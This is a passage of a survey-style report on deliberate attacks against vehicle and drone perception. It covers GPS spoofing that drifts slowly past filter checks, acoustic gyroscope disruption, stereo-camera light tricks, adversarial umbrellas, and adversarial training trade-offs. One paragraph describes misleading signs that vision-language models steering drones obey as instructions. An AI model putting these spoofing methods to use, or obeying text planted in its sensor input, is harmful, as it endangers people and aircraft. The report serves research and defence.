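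SIB can also create false signs, and here the memory helps the attacker. Its hiding attack succeeded more often than its appearing attack frame by frame, but less often when the memory was included. The estimated success rates with memory were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing in the white-box test, and 12.4% and 64.2% against models the attack was not designed for. These are predictions from research detectors, and Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the four cars.

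The cars' memory of stop signs can't be the whole reason the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six patterns it faced, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter too, but the researchers could not check because the cars' software is secret.

The 2025 attack that used an image generator to redesign whole signs misled the recognition systems in two production cars, so production cars do not resist every sign attack. The roadside laser tests on lidar reached realistic speeds, but they used research vehicles.

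People have also deliberately interfered with driverless cars on public roads using a much cruder method that requires no knowledge of the software. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping is safer than driving on, but a stopped car can block a street.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It detects its surroundings with cameras alone.

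The investigation began with four crashes and moved to a more thorough stage on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice opening that stage, lists nine crashes, including one fatal crash and one that caused an injury. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the notice identifies six more recent incidents for analysis.

The suspected defect includes the software meant to detect when conditions such as fog degrade the cameras' view and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began removing radar in mid-2021. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or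 never detected it.

A late warning is of little use at high speed. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers about 27 metres per second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 40 metres before starting to brake. Until the warning comes, the driver may have no reason to suspect the system has missed anything.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

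In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates glare problems. When the investigation moved to its second stage, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update to the warning software or which cars had it.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count also does not give a crash rate, because NHTSA's notices do not include how far the cars drove in poor visibility.

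### The request about "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. In the fourth, NHTSA asks for emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. It also asks Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design changes.

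Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets this as a challenge to the decision to remove radar. The letter partly supports that reading, because it says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of relying on cameras alone and to changes in the warning software. But the letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone does not show that Tesla's engineers wanted to keep radar or that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

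NHTSA also asks for the system's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. If Tesla tested both designs in the same conditions, the results would show the effect of removing radar much better than the crash reports do.

In its letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It asks about changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. Like any designer who sets a detector's threshold, Tesla must trade false alarms against missed hazards, but here the driver may also get no noticeable warning of a missed hazard.

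NHTSA is also examining what Tesla told drivers. Musk wrote on X that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a claim that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In its letter, NHTSA asks whether his statement matches the system's intended and demonstrated abilities. A driver who believed Musk would have less reason to take over when visibility got worse.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us". The public may not see the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so the agency has no public version of it.

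As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is normally the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, and the stage usually takes up to 18 months. On that schedule, the investigation would end by about September 2027.

### Working sensors in Tempe

The Uber crash in Tempe shows that having several kinds of sensor is not enough to prevent a collision. Radar and lidar both detected the woman with the bicycle in time despite the darkness, but the software lost the benefit of that early detection because it discarded her tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

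The NTSB found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Its predictions of her path depended on whichever label it had chosen at that moment. Data from another sensor feeding the same tracker would have been subject to the same rules.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking with its own sensors and software, but Uber's design disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash for the NTSB. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but the results suggest that a simpler system kept separate from Uber's tracker could have saved the woman's life.

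In the Tesla crashes, the warning software failed to report that the cameras' view was poor. Radar might help with that problem, but it would not have fixed the one in Tempe, where the sensors had useful data and the software that processed it used it poorly.

### A pole that a Waymo car judged harmless

Waymo's driverless cars have also hit things that their sensors could detect. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley to pick up a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. The next month, Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless cars.

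Waymo said that the software had given the pole a low "damage score", meaning that it underestimated the harm a collision would do. The map also lacked the hard edge of the roadway in the alley. The company corrected both. The car was from Waymo's previous generation, which carried more sensors than the current one, so the problem was not a lack of sensors. A perception system has to work out an object's properties as well as its location, because a car can safely drive through a drifting plastic bag but not through a pole.

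### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless good. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

A difference that large would be unlikely if the perception system often missed other road users in ordinary traffic. Nobody is at the wheel to correct for a missed pedestrian, so the figure measures the automated system more directly than a crash rate for Tesla's FSD would, since FSD has a driver who can step in.

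But Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on what counts as a comparable human driver. The company has to match human driving to the roads and cities where its cars operate, and allow for minor injury crashes that people never report to the police. Different choices would change the percentage, but Waymo's would have to be badly wrong to account for a gap of 82%.

Even a fair comparison would measure the whole service, not perception alone. Cautious speeds, detailed maps, quick braking and the choice of where to operate can all prevent crashes. Cautious driving can also hide perception errors, because a car that detects a cyclist two seconds late may still stop in time if it is moving slowly. Some of the remaining crashes, such as when another driver rear-ends a stationary Waymo car, have little to do with Waymo's perception.

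The crash record also provides little evidence about deliberate deception. If attacks are rare on the roads where Waymo operates, a car that any well-made attack could fool would have almost the same crash rate as one that could resist them all. The figure does not show whether cars need lidar and radar either, because Waymo and Tesla differ in their software, maps, roads and use of human drivers as well as in their sensors.

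Records of late and missed detections, including the many that never lead to a crash, would be more informative about perception itself. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for similar data on its visibility warnings: how often the software recognised a degraded view, missed one or raised a false alarm.

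## How do the limits differ for drones?

A drone has to hold itself in the air while it senses its surroundings, so every sensor it carries costs flying time. In a simple model of a hovering aircraft with fixed rotors, the power P needed to stay up rises faster than the total mass m:

P ∝ m^(3/2).

DJI's Mini 4 Pro, a popular camera drone, weighs just under 250 grams. Adding a 100-gram lidar would raise its mass by 40% and its hovering power by about 66%. The added weight alone would cut the drone's flying time by about 40%. The same lidar would make no noticeable difference to a car.

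Size and price also make lidar and radar less practical for drones. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) say in *DoubleStar* that high-end drones therefore usually judge distance with a stereo camera, which compares the images from two lenses. A cheaper drone may have only a satellite receiver, motion sensors, a compass, an altimeter and one camera. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), small drones typically lack the redundancy that robust fusion needs. Many have just one sensor that measures horizontal position directly, so they have no second direct measurement to check it against.

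Stopping is also harder for a drone. A car that loses its perception can brake, and it needs no sensors to stay where it is. A hovering drone has to correct its tilt many times a second, and it needs an estimate of its own movement to avoid drifting with the wind. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Landing ends the flight safely only if the ground below is clear, and the battery limits how long the drone can wait for its sensors to recover.

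### How the flight software combines its sensors

PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots, combine their sensors with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter that handles turning and tilting. The filter predicts the drone's position from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, then compares the prediction with the position from the satellite receiver. If the gap between them is implausibly large, the filter rejects the satellite reading. Otherwise it moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction of the gap.

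A camera can also supply readings through visual odometry, which estimates the drone's movement from successive images. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)* lists visual odometry among the sources that the autopilot's default filter accepts.

Without satellite positioning or a camera, the filter can estimate much less. PX4's *Using the ECL EKF* describes a basic mode that estimates the drone's rotation, height and vertical speed, but not its horizontal position. In this mode, the drone can stay level and hold its height while the wind carries it away.

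Motion sensors can fill the gap only briefly. The software has to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, and a one-degree error in its tilt estimate leaves part of gravity in the result as a false sideways acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared. The position error reaches about 9 metres after 10 seconds and 77 metres after 30.

Jamming is noticeable because the satellite readings disappear, but slow falsification gives no such sign. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) models this falsification by adding a term a(t), chosen by the attacker, to each satellite reading, so that the filter's position estimate gradually drifts from the true position.

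Suppose that the filter receives one reading a second, rejects any that is more than 5 metres from its prediction, and uses K = 0.2. A sudden jump of 30 metres fails the check. If the attacker instead moves the false position by u = 0.5 metres every second, the gap settles at

r = u/K = 2.5 metres,

which is well inside the limit. After a minute the false position is 30 metres off, and the filter's estimate is wrong by 28 metres, although no single reading looked suspicious. Real filters also estimate speed and use more varied checks, but a slow falsification can mislead them in the same way.

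*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) shows this drift on PX4 in a simulator. The attack began 15 seconds into the flight, and the drone's estimated position drifted away from its true position even though the filter was checking each reading. The researchers inserted the false values between the simulated sensors and the autopilot, so the experiment tested the filter but not how hard it is to transmit a convincing signal.

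A stricter check would not necessarily help. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024), in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, studied a drone with only satellite positioning and motion sensors. They prove that if the drone's control system is strongly stable, meaning that flights which start differently but receive the same commands quickly converge, an attacker can push it arbitrarily far off course in a way no anomaly detector can catch. Good autopilots are designed to be stable, so better control does not remove the problem. Intuitively, the attack works because accelerometers and gyroscopes measure movement and not location. If the attacker shifts the drone gently enough, they record what they would on an ordinary flight.

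Designers have to tolerate ordinary errors in satellite positioning, so most defences for single drones ignore false offsets of up to about 10 metres, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). An error of that size is often harmless to a drone flying alone in open air, but in a swarm it may be larger than the distance to the next drone.

### Capturing a drone with false GPS signals

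In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that false GPS coordinates had tricked it into landing. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call this claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals that are extremely hard to imitate. Civilian GPS signals had no such protection, and the three University of Texas researchers tested whether someone could take over a drone that relied on them.

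The US Department of Homeland Security invited researchers to test GPS spoofing on a drone at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012. The drone was a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about 1.5 metres long that weighed about 4.5 kilograms, similar to those that police forces used. It hovered automatically about 18 metres above the ground, some 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals at first matched the real ones to within a few metres, so the receiver switched to the stronger copies without an obvious jump. The operator then added a false velocity. The navigation filter's position estimate moved away from the hover point, and the autopilot flew the helicopter the opposite way to compensate.

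In the test, the Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and did not use the height that GPS reported. But its filter used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, so false GPS data still entered the estimate. When the operator faked a climb, the helicopter descended sharply, and this worked in each of the last three captures. It happened even though the altimeter was working correctly and supplied the only direct measurement of height.

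Shepard and colleagues had a safety pilot ready to take over, and their operator had to know the helicopter's true position to within metres at all times. They concluded that it is easy to crash a drone with such equipment but hard to steer it precisely. Unmanned Systems Technology's trade report *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the drone as unprotected and the conditions as ideal.

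The same laboratory developed the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014). The paper defines a drone as captured once an attacker gains the ability to eventually dictate its estimated position and velocity. The drone's actual movement also depends on its autopilot and its intended route. In a field test, the researchers achieved capture and rudimentary control of a rotorcraft, which then built up navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed.

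Newer drones have better software and more cameras, but disrupting them is still easier than steering them. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) transmitted false GPS signals to popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. The drones were still vulnerable, but taking over completely required an operator to adjust the signals carefully in real time. Outdoors, an attacker would also have to follow a distant drone.

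### Sound that disturbs gyroscopes

The gyroscopes in small drones are microscopic mechanical devices. A mass vibrates in one direction, rotation pushes it sideways, and the chip measures the sideways movement. A loud tone at the device's resonant frequency can shake the mass sideways too, and the chip then registers rotation that is not happening.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues played tones to 15 types of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. The spread of their readings grew by up to 31 times. Manufacturers usually try to set the resonant frequency above the range of human hearing, but some of the seven responded to audible sound.

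The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the gyroscope's readings without filtering or checking them, so the commands to its rotors swung between minimum and maximum. The other drone was unaffected because its gyroscope resonated only in the axis that measures heading, which the drone's compass also measured.

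The difference between the two drones is a small example of useful redundancy. A compass and a gyroscope work on different principles, and sound disturbed only the gyroscope. The first drone's weak point was tilt, where a drone has the least time to recover. A drone falling from 18 metres reaches the ground in about two seconds.

Because of the speaker's position, the experiment provides only limited evidence about attacks from a distance. Son and colleagues calculated that a source producing 140 decibels at 1 metre could work from 37.58 metres away, since sound loses 20·log₁₀(d) decibels between 1 metre and d metres. They did not test this, and the figure is more precise than the method justifies. Wind, the drone's casing and rotor noise could all change the range, and the attacker would have to keep the sound aimed at a moving target.

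The early remedies all require new hardware. One cheap option is to surround the gyroscope with foam, and others change the chip's structure or circuits. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead worked on recovering the true readings of both gyroscopes and accelerometers during an attack.

### From satellites to cameras

Jamming has given drone makers a strong reason to rely less on satellites. During the war in Ukraine, press reports have described drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, or that use a camera to keep following a target after losing their radio link. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2024 *Forbes* report on Ukraine's introduction of such target-seeking drones. Radio jamming does not affect a camera directly, but darkness, fog, snow and featureless ground do, and someone who controls what the camera sees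 can too.

Many drones hold their position indoors or close to the ground with a downward camera. The software measures optical flow, the movement of the ground's texture through the image. If the texture moves Δp pixels between two images taken Δt seconds apart, the drone's speed is

v = h·Δp/(f·Δt),

where h is its height and f the focal length in pixels. At a height of 2 metres, with a focal length of 300 pixels and 30 images a second, a shift of 3 pixels per image means 0.6 metres per second. The formula assumes that the ground is still. If a pattern on the ground moves instead, a hovering drone follows the pattern because its software is trying to cancel a drift that does not exist.

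Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, used this principle to influence two drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. They also proposed a defence based on RANSAC, a method that estimates movement from many small random samples of tracked points and keeps the estimate that fits the most points. RANSAC can reject a false pattern that supplies a minority of the points, but on a floor with little texture, the false pattern might supply most of them.

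### Light that creates a false obstacle

A stereo camera finds the same feature in its left and right images and measures how far apart the two copies are. If that distance, the disparity, is D pixels and the lenses are b metres apart, the feature's depth is

z = f·b/D.

The software can make a serious error if it pairs two different things. Zhou, Yan and colleagues shone two lights at the camera so that each lens saw a different one as the brightest, and the software matched them as one object. If the lights are s metres apart and z metres away, the wrong match increases the disparity, and the depth becomes

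z′ = z·b/(b + s).

If a drone's lenses are 12 centimetres apart, two lights placed 1 metre apart and 4 metres away create a false obstacle at 0.43 metres. Reflections inside the lenses can create false matches in a similar way. The attacker needs no access to the drone or knowledge of its software.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, which reacts to obstacles less than 6 metres away. They could create a false obstacle that close from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 or 8 metres by day. They also report a range of 15 metres, but at that distance the false depth was 16 metres, which was too far to make the drone stop but could still hide how close a real object was.

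In flight, the attack stopped the drone from 7 metres away. The drone stayed stopped even while the pilot pushed the control forward, because its obstacle-avoidance system takes priority over the pilot. An attacker who deceives a safety function like this can therefore overrule the pilot too. When the drone was following a person automatically, the false obstacle made it drift off in another direction.

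### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Some drones can follow a person automatically. The operator selects the person on a screen, a network tracks them from image to image, and the drone flies so as to keep their box the same size. A shrinking box normally means that the person is moving away. If a drone starts at a distance d₀ from a person of height w, and the tracker's box slips onto a smaller patch of height w′, the drone restores the box to its original size by moving to

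d = d₀·w′/w.

A patch half the person's height would bring a drone from 12 metres to 6.

Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas to cause this error. Someone could use such an umbrella against a police drone or a stalker's drone. The researchers first tested the attack on four tracking networks whose internals they knew. For safety, an experimenter imitated the drone's flight by carrying it forward by hand until the box regained its original size.

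Most of the success rates in this test were 100%, but some of the thresholds were easy to meet. A run counted as a success for capture with a net if the drone ended within 9 metres, and the runs began 6 to 12 metres away, so some met the condition at the start. The stricter threshold of 0.5 metres is more informative. Ordinary patterns never pulled the drone that close, but patterns designed to show the tracker an ever smaller target as the drone approached did so every time on both networks the team tested them against.

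The team also flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their software worked. The table gives the share of flights that ended within each distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | n/a | n/a | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | n/a | n/a | 80% |

Only one of the umbrellas worked, and it fooled all three drones. Since the others failed, simply opening an umbrella probably didn't cause the effect. The successful pattern looked roughly like a standing person. It was not one of the patterns designed to keep pulling the drone in, which transferred poorly between networks. With ten flights per drone, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 80%.

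These results provide stronger evidence of vulnerability in commercial products than the sign tests on production cars, where most attacks failed. A car that stores the signs it detects can defeat a hiding attack by detecting the sign once, whereas a following drone continuously reacts to the latest bounding box around its target. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lightest drones also lack the tracking checks that the Mini 4 Pro has.

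Drones run by vision-language models can also treat text they see as an instruction. Besides their tests on driving, Burbano and colleagues used misleading signs against a model that chooses a drone's emergency landing site, and against CloudTrack, a system that finds and follows a described target. The highest success rate they report across all their experiments is 93%, which is not a general rate for drones. They argue that such a system should judge whether an instruction suits its physical situation and mission. For an emergency landing, that would mean checking that an area is empty, whatever a sign there says.

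### What aviation rules require

In 2012, Shepard and colleagues proposed a test for deception. Non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) would have to face four standard GPS attacks in a laboratory, passing if each attack had no effect or set off a detector. The weight limit would have exempted the Hornet Mini that the team had just captured. Aviation authorities have instead mostly concentrated on accidental failures and left deliberate interference to separate security rules.

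Detect-and-avoid requirements show the difference. A drone flying beyond its operator's sight needs some way to keep clear of other aircraft, since no pilot is looking out of a window. Engineers grade such a system by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near-collision with the system / chance without it.

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents nine in ten near-collisions. The calculation averages over many simulated encounters with ordinary traffic, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an aircraft or signal designed to defeat it. Many drones detect traffic by receiving ADS-B, the radio messages in which aircraft broadcast their positions. These messages carry no proof of who sent them, and aircraft usually calculate the positions from satellite signals. False satellite signals could corrupt both a drone's estimate of its own position and the reported positions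 of the aircraft around it.

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which European regulators use to decide how much evidence an operator must provide for flights of intermediate risk. The operator first rates the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the danger to other aircraft. The two ratings determine which of six assurance levels applies, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone, its crew and its procedures. In the riskiest airspace, SORA requires a risk ratio of 0.1 or less. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2025. The main method excludes most security questions, but it does cover protection of the aircraft's systems against unlawful electromagnetic interference, and JARUS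 has written a separate extension on cyber safety.

EASA's guidance on machine learning deals with deception more explicitly. In the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned system will work, show that their training data cover those conditions, and identify security threats specific to machine learning, including adversarial examples. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 the agency opened consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI. Asking a developer to identify and address a threat does not establish how much resistance is enough.

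In 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, were still drafting a joint process for certifying learned systems, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft concentrates on showing that a trained model meets its requirements, from the choice of data to the finished software. Existing aviation security standards cover intentional interference, so a developer has to combine them with the draft to argue that a learned detector can withstand an attack.

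In the United States, drone operators have traditionally needed individual permission to fly beyond their own sight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed general rules for such flights, called Part 108. Under the proposal, drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position and, in some busier areas, also detect aircraft that do not. The proposal also includes cybersecurity requirements, mainly to protect networks, devices and data from unauthorised access. An attacker using a false satellite signal or a printed umbrella needs no such access, because the drone picks up the misleading input through a sensor that is working as designed.

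## Does making perception robust to attack make it less accurate?

With present methods, training a model to resist attack usually lowers its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The training raises robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. Researchers disagree about whether raising one has to lower the other. The answer matters for vehicles because they meet ordinary pedestrians far more often than attackers.

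### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average loss J as low as possible on the training images. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, instead lowers the loss on the most harmful version of each image that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max of J(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

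Here f is the network with weights θ, x is an image, y is its label, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the limit on each pixel. Nobody can calculate the exact maximum for a large network, so the training software approximates it for each batch of images:

1. It adds a small random change to each image.
2. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and moves the pixel one small step in that direction.
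3. It pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often ten times.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps of 2/255 each and a limit of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. With ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster versions exist, but they produce less robust models. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with a standard set of attacks, three entries built for speed have robust accuracies of 43% to 45%, compared with 74% for the best model.

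In the simple pedestrian detector with 10,000 pixels, an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training therefore penalises every weight, so the model may ignore pixels that each carry only a little information. Many such pixels together can carry a lot of information, and ignoring them may make the model less accurate.

### An example in which the two goals conflict

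In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this idea for an imaginary classifier that has to choose between two equally common labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features each vary randomly around η times the label, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one alone gives the right label only about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change cannot flip the strong feature, because it is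 always +1 or −1.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 10 mistakes on 1,000 ordinary examples. In 950 of these examples, the strong feature and the weak ones point to the same, correct label. In the other 50, they disagree, and the weak features are right. Even if all 10 mistakes fall among those 50, the classifier follows the strong feature in only 20% of them.

The attacker then flips the weak features in all 1,000 examples. In 950 of them, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these from ordinary disagreements between the features, so it predicts the strong feature's label 20% of the time and gets 190 right. In the remaining 50, every feature points to the wrong label, so the classifier gets them all wrong and its robust accuracy is 19%.

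The general bound follows in the same way. Let p be the probability that the strong feature is right, a the classifier's error rate when the features agree in ordinary data, and b its error rate when they disagree. Then

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

robust accuracy = (1 − p)·a + p·b.

If the clean error is at most δ and p is at least a half, multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

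With p = 0.95, the upper bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. As clean accuracy rises from 96% to 100%, the bound falls from 76% to zero.

The bound holds for every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data. But Tsipras and colleagues' example depends on the assumptions that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can shift the weak features far enough to imitate the other label. They proved that such a conflict can exist, but they did not show that photographs of roads contain one.

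*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in this example are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. In ordinary data, an input with a positive strong feature and negative weak ones almost always has the label −1, so −1 is the best available prediction. This objection is weaker on a road, because altering the image does not change whether a pedestrian is there.

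### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a training method called TRADES that lets designers choose the balance. They start from the fact that a model fails under attack either because it was already wrong or because it was right but close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push the input across:

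robust error = clean error + boundary error.

TRADES has a separate term for each part:

minimise over θ: average of [ J(f(x), y) + β·max J(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ is any version of x within the attack limit. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs for x and x′, whether or not the outputs are correct. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance. At zero, the method becomes ordinary training. If β is extremely large, the safest solution is to give every image the same label, which no attacker can change.

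The table shows the results of raising β for a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 gained about one point for each point lost. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task.

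### Are real images far enough apart for both?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". Suppose that an attack can change each pixel by at most ε, and that any two images with different labels differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. An altered image is then always closer to its original than to any image with a different label, so a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest known image would classify all the known images correctly, even under attack. The image collections that the paper examined met this condition, with images of different classes three to seven times the usual ε apart.

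This does not contradict the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, because in their example the attacker can make one class look like the other. But it shows that their example is a poor model of these image collections. A classifier that works on known images may still fail on new ones, and the paper acknowledges that its result does not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on every image of the same kind.

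Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that classes are closer together than the distances between CIFAR-10 images suggest. They showed people images from this dataset that an attack had changed by up to 8/255 per pixel to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimate that people would also mislabel about 10% of attacked images, because the changes make a horse, for example, look like something else. An attacker can make such an image even if the dataset contains no other image that close to the original.

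Others blame much of the trade-off on a lack of data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) produced several models that RobustBench has since scored at the same limit of 8/255.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | No | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Large | Yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Smaller | Yes | 89.5% | 62.8% |

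Extra images improved both of the larger network's scores, by 5.8 and 8.8 points. Using the larger network instead of the smaller one also improved both scores, but by less. Robust models must therefore lose some of their accuracy because they have too little training data or too small a network.

The extra images don't need human labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a method in which an ordinary model labels new images. The robust model then learns to match those labels and to keep its predictions stable under attack. The method could help carmakers, which collect far more video than people can label.

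Model size also matters in robotics. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found a significant accuracy gap that shrank as models grew, and suggested that even larger models might close it. The type of network matters too. In *RobustART* (2021), training against very small attacks of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers, a newer type of network, but lowered that of convolutional networks, the older standard for images.

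### Accuracy and robustness on standard image tests

In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, the top CIFAR-10 model came from Bartoldson and colleagues. The top robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was 42.7%. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test models on it with a smaller limit. The ImageNet row below shows the result for the strongest of the four models tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), scored on 1,000 images.

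| Test | Limit per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

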